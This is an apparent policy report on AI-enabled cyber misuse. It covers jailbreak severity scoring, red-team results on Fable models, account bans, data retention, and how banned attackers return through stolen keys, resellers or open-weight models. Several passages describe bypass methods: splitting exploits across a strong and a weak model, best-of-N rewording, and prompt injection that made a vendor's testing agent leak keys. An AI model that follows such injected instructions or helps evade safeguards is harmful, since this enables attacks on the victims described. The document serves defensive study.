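By the same reasoning, if weaker models could do everything that Amazon's bypass made Fable do, the bypass would get CJS-0 or close to it. The scale thus builds Anthropic's main argument in the dispute into the scoring. An official who thought the technique could unlock more would score the capability gain higher. The official and Anthropic would still disagree, but they would know that they disagreed about the capability gain.

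### Problems with the scale

The Log4Shell example works well because defenders had years to repair their systems. A jailbreak's capability gain can also shrink because a rival company releases a stronger model. The jailbreak then adds less to what attackers can get elsewhere, but their targets are no safer. If every developer measured its jailbreaks against the others' models, all the severity ratings could fall while the total danger grew.

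Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Those ratings gave security teams a common language but were a poor guide to which flaws to fix first, because they didn't reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or what the affected system did. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap. The same technique matters far more against an agent with access to a company's working systems than against a customer service chatbot. The article also questions whether people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, and suggests that an independent standards group take it over.

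CNAS proposes scoring depth separately, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long agent task. This is useful because a jailbreak can vary in depth, as AISI's did on Fable 5, where it worked well on single questions but much less well on agents. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases 40% of its score on how many developers and models a technique affects, and the rest on the range of subjects it covers and the output it produces. A technique that works on six developers' models therefore scores higher than one that works only on the most capable model, even if the second would help attackers much more.

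### Responding to a new jailbreak

Anthropic wants to use the severity level to decide how fast to act. It promises to start on a temporary fix as soon as it confirms the severity of the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. Anthropic has also promised to quickly tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently.

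Criminals who find a jailbreak are unlikely to report it. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that investigators can study how such an attack got through and look for others like it, though it says this rule has real drawbacks with customers. Reporting also depends on trust. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days of the launch, and the resulting shutdown cut off all of Fable's users. Another company might hesitate to report a similar finding to the government if it expected the same response.

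### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

When Anthropic released Fable 5, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but the company said that someone probably would eventually. Resilient Cyber describes a mathematical argument for the same expectation. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, or how much the chatbot's answer would help the attacker. Developers have to use red-teaming to find out, and the results depend on how hard the testers search.

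The private bounty on Fable 5 had no successes in 2,000 submissions. If each submission had the same independent chance of success, that chance could be as high as 0.15%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 submissions would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Real attackers differ from bounty hunters in skill, time and tools, so their chance could be much higher or lower.

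Attackers may not need a universal jailbreak. Anthropic usually considers narrow ones less severe, but Trajectory Labs used one to get its Firefox exploit. Anthropic expected Fable's safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but not to provide complete safety. Safeguards that strong would deter many criminals, but probably not a government that employs such experts.

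For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is a narrower claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because a critical jailbreak must be universal on a model that gives attackers a lot of help, and also easy to discover and use. A universal jailbreak that took experts weeks to find might not count as critical.

Outside testers found Fable 5.1 hard to break. The security firm 10a Labs sent it more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Another firm, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful answers to two, both dual-use. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

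But Trajectory's testers obtained four working exploits by combining Fable 5.1 with a weaker model. They asked Fable for pieces that looked defensive or educational, and the weaker model supplied the steps that turned them into an attack. All four exploits relied on publicly documented flaws and took a lot of manual work. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable, in which case Fable added little. Anthropic's rules allow every request the testers sent to Fable, so a count of jailbreaks would include none of the four exploits.

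## From a flagged conversation to a banned account

Blocking an answer doesn't stop the user from trying again. To decide whether to ban the account, a developer has to look beyond the flagged request at what else the user has done with the model.

### What starts an investigation

A case can start with a flag from a classifier. Anthropic also acts on leads from its enforcement team and intelligence partners, and on public reports. An outside tip can include evidence that wouldn't be in a developer's own records, such as malicious code recovered from a victim's computer. Anthropic also takes reports from users for the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the EU's rules for online services, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). User reports probably help less against hacking, because the victim normally doesn't see the attacker's conversation.

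Most flags concern innocent users, and there are too many flags for people to review them all. OpenAI therefore sets risk thresholds for whole accounts and considers only accounts that exceed one for closer review. A user who makes dual-use requests can lose access if they show signs of malicious intent or of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. According to SC Media, OpenAI also considers how severe the activity is, whether the user has done it before and what the law requires.

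### Why a pattern reveals more than one request

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. Honest people ask each of these questions, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

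To illustrate with invented numbers how much the combination adds, suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are 20 times as likely as other users to ask each of the three questions. An account that asks one of them has about a 0.2% chance of being an attacker's. If the questions were independent, an account that asked all three would have a 44% chance. The real chance would be lower because the questions aren't independent, since a penetration tester asks all three for much the same reasons as an attacker. Reviewers still have to find out which of the two they are dealing with.

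Other patterns have fewer innocent explanations. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker rewords the same prompt, often hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards. Any one version could come from a curious user, and Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this as an attack that may become visible only across many requests.

A sudden change in how an account is used can also be a sign of misuse. If a shop has used its API key for customer service for a year and commands for searching networks start arriving under that key, someone may have stolen it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved business customers' stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

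### Linking accounts and identifying the operator

Closing one account achieves little if the same person has others. The Russian-speaking malware developer whom OpenAI banned in 2025 used several. To find the others, investigators can look for accounts that share payment details, a network address or pieces of the same unusual code. A shared network address is weak evidence by itself, because everyone in an office may use the same one.

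Anthropic then tries to work out who is behind the activity, where the evidence allows. It can ban an account without knowing who runs it, because it only has to establish that the account broke its rules. Attribution is more useful for understanding what the attacker wants and who else may be a target.

### Measures short of a ban

Often the evidence justifies some action but not a ban. OpenAI can then warn the user, withdraw advanced cyber capabilities, monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests or ask the user to apply for verified access. Asking for verification helps to separate honest users from attackers, because a real penetration tester can show identification and describe their work, which an attacker may not want to do.

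The stricter refusal setting that OpenAI applies to higher-risk accounts on GPT-6 Astra is another such measure. OpenAI has also widened the context its monitoring systems consider for these users, which should help detect harmful projects whose individual requests look innocent.

A defender whom OpenAI wrongly considers high-risk loses most dual-use help, even for requests that would be harmless no matter who made them. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool". After launching GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said it planned to check individual requests instead of accounts in most cases. That would be fairer to honest users, but checks on single requests miss the patterns that account reviews are meant to find. OpenAI uses both request checks and account reviews with Astra.

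Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts break its rules. For API customers, the warnings depend on how much violating traffic comes from the whole account, so a company could receive one because of what its own customers typed. Anthropic can also put an entire organisation on hold because of unusual activity, which locks out members who did nothing wrong. Warnings give honest users a chance to explain or change what they are doing, but they also alert attackers that the developer has noticed them.

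### What a ban cuts off

A ban ends the user's access to the model through that account, so any agent that relies on this access stops working. The ban does not stop malicious programs already running on victims' computers.

Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data or delete their account, but it may restrict the export depending on the violation. In cyber cases, a full chat history could include the malware that led to the ban.

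### What 832 banned accounts were doing

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The team selected these from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail to identify the methods used. It summarised each account's activity and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, or broad aims, such as stealing passwords or avoiding detection. The team recorded 13,873 actions, covering all 14 tactics.

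| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement (moving from machine to machine inside a network) | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Only 54 accounts used it for lateral movement, but other attackers may have done this by hand or with other tools, where Anthropic could not see it.

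Over the year, use shifted slightly towards work inside victims' networks. From the first half to the second, searches for user accounts on compromised systems rose by 8.9% and automated copying of stolen data by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

### How Anthropic scored the risk

The team gave each account a score from 0 to 100 for how concerning its use of AI was. The score is the sum of three parts: the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. It draws on Anthropic's classifiers and threat intelligence from inside and outside the company.

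Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. That works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if it lacks a necessary ingredient. Guru and colleagues add scores instead, because they want to know which cases deserve attention. They describe an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. If this case scored 0 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for potential impact, multiplying would give zero, but adding would give 55 and keep the case visible. Adding also preserves a warning about someone who has written working malware but has no known victim yet. The disadvantage is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

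The average score was 46.8. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, the technique that was the strongest sign of high risk, averaged 56.4. The share of accounts the team rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

### Why skill and technique counts predicted little

Neither an attacker's technical skill nor the number of techniques they used predicted risk well here, though security teams often judge attackers by both. On a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation with risk was 0.28 for skill and 0.27 for the number of techniques, so each accounts for less than 8% of the variation in scores. Skill was originally part of the risk score, which would have inflated its correlation, so the team removed it from the score before calculating that correlation.

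One likely reason is that the model supplies skills the user lacks. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The median for the whole sample was also 16, a number that might once have suggested a well-resourced group.

The largely autonomous espionage campaign of 2025 shows that counting techniques can understate risk. The attackers used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many, and several low-risk users used more, yet the campaign received a risk score of 100. Its operators had built software that let Claude Code carry out successive stages of an attack and decide what to do next. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for this kind of orchestration. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and probes to cover techniques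 associated with high scores, and it is developing ways to detect long autonomous attacks that the catalogue doesn't describe.

### How far to trust the study

The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Someone who asked for a few harmless-looking pieces of code is less likely to be in it than someone who ran a whole attack through Claude. The selection could also have made the link between skill and risk look weaker. If Anthropic noticed unskilled users mainly when they did something obviously dangerous, the sample would leave out harmless beginners, and the beginners in it would look unusually risky.

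Anthropic also did the scoring itself, partly with its own classifiers. Some results may follow from how it defined the score. An account that uses Claude to move through a victim's network has probably already broken in, which counts towards impact. It would tend to score higher than an account that only writes malware, even if the malware later did more damage. The finding about lateral movement is based on only 54 accounts.

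Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise in the share of high-risk accounts from 33% to 56%. If Anthropic became better at spotting attacks inside networks, that share would rise even if attackers behaved as before. The team cites a shift towards such attacks as evidence of a real change, but the shift was small compared with the jump in scores, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Attackers may have used similar techniques with much more automation, or Anthropic may have learned more about each case. The study can't separate these explanations. It also can't establish how many attackers use AI, because the sample size depends on how many accounts Anthropic finds and chooses to include.

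The case against judging an operation's danger by counting its techniques is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the sample being typical. The espionage campaign alone shows that a very dangerous operation can have an ordinary-looking list of techniques.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

A user who thinks Anthropic has banned them by mistake can log in to the banned account and fill out an appeal form, which the company's Safeguards team reviews. Members of an organisation on hold can also request a review. Security workers may struggle to get a ban overturned, because the records that look suspicious may be accurate. They have to show that a system's owner permitted the work, which the conversation can't prove.

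Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't measure how often the company wrongly bans people for hacking. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to nearly 11% as the number of bans grew almost eightfold. That share was also about 3% in the first half of 2025, based on figures from Anthropic (2025).

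The increase suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes when it banned many more people, although it may also have become more willing to reverse its decisions. The overturned bans equal about 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026. The true error rate is probably higher, because some innocent people never appeal, but it is probably well below 11%, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

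### How long developers keep conversations

Investigators can look for patterns only in stored conversations. Many businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic kept no prompts or answers after processing a request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it excluded both models from this arrangement and required 30 days' storage. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode existing agreements. Consumer subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

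The stolen API key described earlier was in use for about three weeks, so a 30-day record could have covered the whole case. It would not cover all the activity of spies who stay in a network for months, unless an early flag led Anthropic to keep the data longer.

Storing conversations also exposes honest customers' secrets to more people. Under Anthropic's rules for these business customers, no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, lets the company use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of harmful content, even if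 the user has opted out of training. If most flags are mistaken, many of these conversations belong to people who did nothing wrong.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't use the new models under these rules, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use. In August, Anthropic still called retention essential for catching attacks spread over many requests. It also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. The same month, OpenAI announced an alternative that allowed zero retention, and in early September Anthropic dropped its requirement for eligible customers.

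### When the customer holds the records

Both companies' replacements search for patterns across conversations without requiring company staff to read them. Customers can keep the records in storage they control. OpenAI will also let customers store them on its systems, encrypted with keys that OpenAI doesn't have. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's earlier checks for zero-retention customers judged each exchange separately, so they would have missed Houze's example.

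The two systems differ in who can act on an alert. OpenAI receives the type and severity of the activity and can use this to decide whether to restrict the customer. Its investigators can't open the conversation to check for a false alarm, so a customer that wants to appeal may have to share the material it wanted to keep private. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must then find people to work through the alerts.

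Anthropic's approach suits a bank whose API key has been stolen, because the bank wants to stop the thief and knows what its own staff normally do. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, since the alerts would go to the people under suspicion. Offering the system only to eligible organisations reduces this risk, but a dishonest employee who handles the alerts could still ignore them.

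Anthropic also promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. Anthropic says that analysing each exchange and then discarding it is not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse, so this arrangement left a gap in its monitoring.

Cloud platforms divide the evidence further. When businesses use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the stored conversations stay in Amazon's or Google's systems under the June rules. If an attacker used one account on Claude's website and another through Amazon, the records would be in two places, and investigators would find it harder to recognise that both accounts belonged to the same person.

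## How blocked users regain access or switch models

A ban closes one account, but the person behind it may move to another account, provider or model, which is called displacement. They still face nearly all of the developer's safeguards if they open a new account with the same developer, but almost none if they download an open-weight model.

### New accounts

The simplest way for a blocked user to regain access is to sign up again. The new account uses the same model, with the same refusals and classifiers, and the developer can close it too. But it starts with no strikes, and OpenAI's stricter settings for higher-risk accounts don't apply until the user does something suspicious or investigators link the account to an old one.

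In a June 2025 case that OpenAI named ScopeCreep, a Russian-speaking malware author used throwaway accounts from the start. The author registered each one with a temporary email address, used it for a single conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. OpenAI's detection system still found the activity, and the company banned all the linked accounts. Investigators learned about the malware and the servers that controlled it from code and error messages the author had pasted into ChatGPT. OpenAI also worked with a code-hosting site to remove the malware, which the author had disguised as a popular tool for video games. OpenAI saw no sign that the malware had spread widely.

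OpenAI can therefore still detect a user who relies on throwaway accounts, although this case is no evidence about authors it missed. Two groups that OpenAI had banned for covert political propaganda also came back. A marketing firm in the Philippines tried to return several times, and an operation with likely links to Iran returned within a year of its first ban. The Iran-linked operation kept its projects more separate the second time, so people may also learn from a ban how to hide better.

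Well-funded actors can open accounts in bulk. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training another model. That project needed millions of exchanges a day, while a hacker may need only one working account at a time.

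### Stolen API keys

According to Anthropic, an attacker can sell a stolen API key or use it for computing that someone else pays for, and the key hides the attacker because the activity appears under the owner's name. Refusals and classifiers still apply, since the key gives access to the same model. Account checks work less well because the developer sees a customer with a good record.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it, took AI keys during several break-ins. Anthropic tracks these affiliates as GTG-50014. They are the intruders mentioned earlier who used one victim's key for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit. One of them also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

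A lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, built a program to search for keys that companies had accidentally left in their published software, test them and rotate among those that worked. This mixed the hacktivist's traffic with that of the keys' rightful owners. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. It targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and breached at least 14.

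Both the developer and the owner can revoke a stolen key. The owner may notice the theft first, for example from an unexpected bill, and can find out how the key leaked. But revoking one key does little to stop someone who has many stolen keys.

A third group, a Russian-speaking criminal actor called GTG-50020, attacked AI companies. It had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The group planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read, and the system revealed the vendor's keys for several providers' models. The group then switched to those keys for its own attacks. In about four days, it tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies.

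The group's stated goal was to access an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen methods, and all failed. Its keys came from customers' systems, and it never got into Anthropic's own. A vendor's ordinary key works only for the models the vendor may use, which limits what a thief can reach with it. This protection is weaker when contractors or other outsiders are allowed to use a restricted model, as when a Discord group reportedly reached Mythos through a contractor's access.

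### Illicit resellers

Attackers can buy access from illicit resellers instead of stealing keys themselves. The resellers get stolen keys from brokers, offer cheap access to well-known models, and replace each key when its credit runs out. Buyers don't need an account in their own name or any skill at finding keys.

If a reseller of stolen keys actually passes requests on to the advertised model, that model's refusals and classifiers still apply. The developer can revoke the keys but can't ban the buyers, because their requests arrive mixed together under the theft victims' names and only the reseller knows who the buyers are. Police can pursue the reseller, and the companies that host its website or process its payments can cut it off.

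Buyers also have little protection against the reseller. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A customer's account could therefore be used for someone else's attacks and might then be banned.

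### Other companies' models

A ban by OpenAI doesn't affect a user's account with Anthropic or Google. The other company's safeguards apply in full, but that company starts without the evidence that led to OpenAI's ban, and only it can close the account.

Many attackers use several models before any developer bans them, so they can continue with the others after losing access to one. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. In 2025, it found people connected to known Chinese hacking groups exploring how to automate break-ins with both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The hacktivist GTG-50029 used agents to check findings from different models.

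Investigators can sometimes connect a banned user to later activity on another company's model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a propaganda operation exposed by Anthropic was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published a detailed account. The two companies had caught the actor separately, and OpenAI's ban didn't prevent the move, but investigators learned from it afterwards.

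### Open-weight models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency mainly blamed the wide availability of automated attack frameworks, which security professionals had originally built to test their own defences. Attackers were combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC's finding shows that attackers use both open models and resellers, but not how many turned to them because of a ban. Some may never have had an account with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

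Developers keep little control over a model once people can download it, even if they release it cautiously. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai considered its model GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed the download by two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training goes with the model when someone downloads it.

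*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, a competitor, but tests by the UK government's AISI had a similar result. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking tasks in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

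Other companies can still interfere with some uses of open-weight models. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people rent computers or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. Either kind of company can close a customer's account, and one that runs the model can also screen requests. Attackers who own enough hardware avoid both controls, leaving victims to rely on their own defences.

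### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, give similar figures.

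| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
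| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three newer simulated networks | Mythos 5 | 4 months to launch, 5 to download |

These tests differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. AISI trusts its short tasks more than its simulated networks because it has many more short tasks.

Open models can seem further behind just after closed models improve sharply. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models. By November, anyone could download its successor, K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5, the model Anthropic had restricted to vetted organisations in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, presumably the one that GPT-6.2 Astra took over in all of its runs.

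A weaker model may stall partway through an attack that a stronger one would continue. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stopped making progress. A skilled attacker could perhaps take over at that point, but a beginner probably couldn't.

Attackers who switch models may also save money. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

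A model that trails the best by half a year can still be dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes repaired and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. It used about $1,000 of computing to produce an attack that could read the files of anyone who opened a malicious web page.

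### What faster bans cost an attacker

A simple model shows what a developer gains by closing accounts sooner. Suppose an account lasts T days before a ban, and the attacker then needs r days and c dollars to replace it. Then:

share of time with access = T / (T + r)

cost per day of access = c / T

In a hypothetical case, replacing a banned account takes an attacker one day and costs $50. If each account lasts 20 days, the attacker has access 95% of the time and pays $2.50 per day of access. If the developer bans accounts after two days instead, access falls to 67% of the time and the cost per day of access rises to $25.

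An attacker can avoid gaps in access by buying spare accounts in advance. Access then stays close to 100%, and faster bans only raise the price. Linking accounts to the same attacker is therefore important. If the developer finds four spares along with the active account and closes all five, the attacker loses $250 of accounts for two days of access, or $125 a day, and has to wait for a replacement again. Stolen keys weaken bans further, because an attacker with a stock of them pays almost nothing for the next one and can switch at once.

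Even $125 a day is a small expense for a successful extortionist. GTG-50020 sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from one break-in. The daily price might put off a beginner who has not yet earned anything.

For bans to disrupt an attack, accounts also have to last for much less time than the attack takes. The three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems and the 34-hour theft of login tokens described earlier would both finish within two days. A two-day limit would be a greater obstacle to spies who want to read a ministry's mail for months, since they would have to regain access repeatedly. Some attackers prepare for interruptions. One espionage group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions so that its agents could resume where they had stopped.

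The formula measures access to one developer's models, not time spent attacking. An attacker who runs an open-weight model while banned can keep attacking, so the ban means a day with a weaker tool. They will switch to the open-weight model permanently once the better model's advantage no longer justifies the effort of regaining access.

### Countermeasures and their costs to honest users

Identity checks make replacement accounts slower and more expensive to get. If the check in the example raised the cost to $300 and the delay to seven days, an attacker whose accounts lasted two days would have access 22% of the time, at $150 per day of access. But criminals can get verified accounts too. Anthropic found that GTG-50020 had used automation to pass identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces, and had stored the resulting accounts for later. The group also tricked people into completing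 a real check and took over their verified sessions. Identity checks at sign-up don't stop an attacker who uses a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed them.

OpenAI and Anthropic use identity checks mainly for riskier work, through verified access. Demanding identification from everyone would shut out people without accepted documents and involve collecting personal data that thieves could steal.

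Developers and code-hosting sites can also scan public code for exposed keys and revoke them, but they have to act quickly because criminals scan too. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Revoking a key at once may break the owner's product without warning, while contacting the owner first gives a thief more time. Scanning also misses keys stolen from inside a company's network, but an expiry date limits how long a thief can use them. Anthropic now sets a seven-day limit on keys in part of its verification programme. Under that limit, the key that ShinyHunters affiliates used for three weeks would have worked for at most one week, though customers have to replace their keys every week.

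Regional limits are easier to get around. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, yet in 2025 it banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose users behaved like North Korean hackers, although it couldn't confirm who they were. Anthropic forbids use from China, but it traced one hacking operation on Claude to people probably in the Chinese city of Changsha. Propaganda groups have hidden their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and services that disguise a user's network address. An honest programmer in a blocked country is less likely to take these steps, and one elsewhere who disguises their address for privacy may appear to be evading a block.

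AI companies can share signals to help catch blocked users who switch to another company's model. OpenAI passed indicators of compromise from the Korean-language accounts to its partners, who could then look for the same traces on their own services. In another case, it banned accounts that overlapped with a known Chinese espionage group, including one whose email address had reportedly been used to send phishing messages. An email match like that is strong evidence, but a shared network address is much weaker. If companies acted on such weak matches automatically, one company's mistake could lock a penetration tester out of every major model. The tester would have to appeal to each company separately, perhaps without knowing where the error began.

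### Does displacement make bans futile?

The case that open-weight models help attackers has become stronger as the models have improved. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that they are already extremely useful for orchestrating attacks, even though Kimi 2.5, a model from early 2026, was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the cybercrime business doesn't depend on any single difficult task, so criminals could gain more from a private agent that helps with many tasks than from the best exploit writer.

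Many of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report could probably have done much of the same work without Claude. None of their hacking operations involved Anthropic's strongest models, and since June anyone has been able to download a model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February. A ban can also push an attacker to a model the developer can't monitor. OpenAI learned about ScopeCreep because its author kept asking ChatGPT for help. If the author had used a model on their own computer, OpenAI would have had nothing to find.

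Attackers still go to a lot of trouble to use closed models. Stolen keys are free and hide the user, which is part of their appeal, so the trade in keys doesn't prove that attackers need the strongest model. GTG-50020's search for an unreleased Claude model is better evidence of that need, because ordinary stolen keys already gave it free computing and hid its identity.

Delay also helps if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. During those months, defenders with access to the strongest models can find and fix flaws that an open-weight model would miss. They lose this benefit if they don't install the fixes, and a shorter lag reduces it.

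The companies' reports don't show how often bans work, because they include only the people whom investigators caught returning. Developers can't distinguish someone who gave up from someone who came back unnoticed. A ban's effect probably depends most on the target. The NCSC found that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An attacker loses little by switching to an open-weight model if the target has such weaknesses. But losing access could stop an attack on a well-defended network that attackers can break into only with the newest closed models, at least until an open-weight model is capable enough.

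## What cutting off access did to campaigns under way

By the time a developer closes an attacker's account, the attacker may already have robbed some victims and be targeting others. The ban's effect depends on how much of the campaign is left and how much of the remaining work needs the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have described five campaigns in enough detail to examine this, but they have not said which day the misuse began in any of them, and they have said how long the bans took in only one.

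### An extortionist with 17 possible victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, tracked as GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside victims' networks and helped decide which files to copy. It also analysed the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, and wrote ransom notes that appeared when their computers started up. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

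Anthropic's investigators found the campaign through ad hoc threat hunting, meaning they were searching for misuse themselves rather than following up a routine alert. The company later dated its findings to June 2025 but has not said when the misuse started or when it closed the accounts. It began building a classifier for this kind of activity afterwards, so its existing classifiers probably did not detect it reliably.

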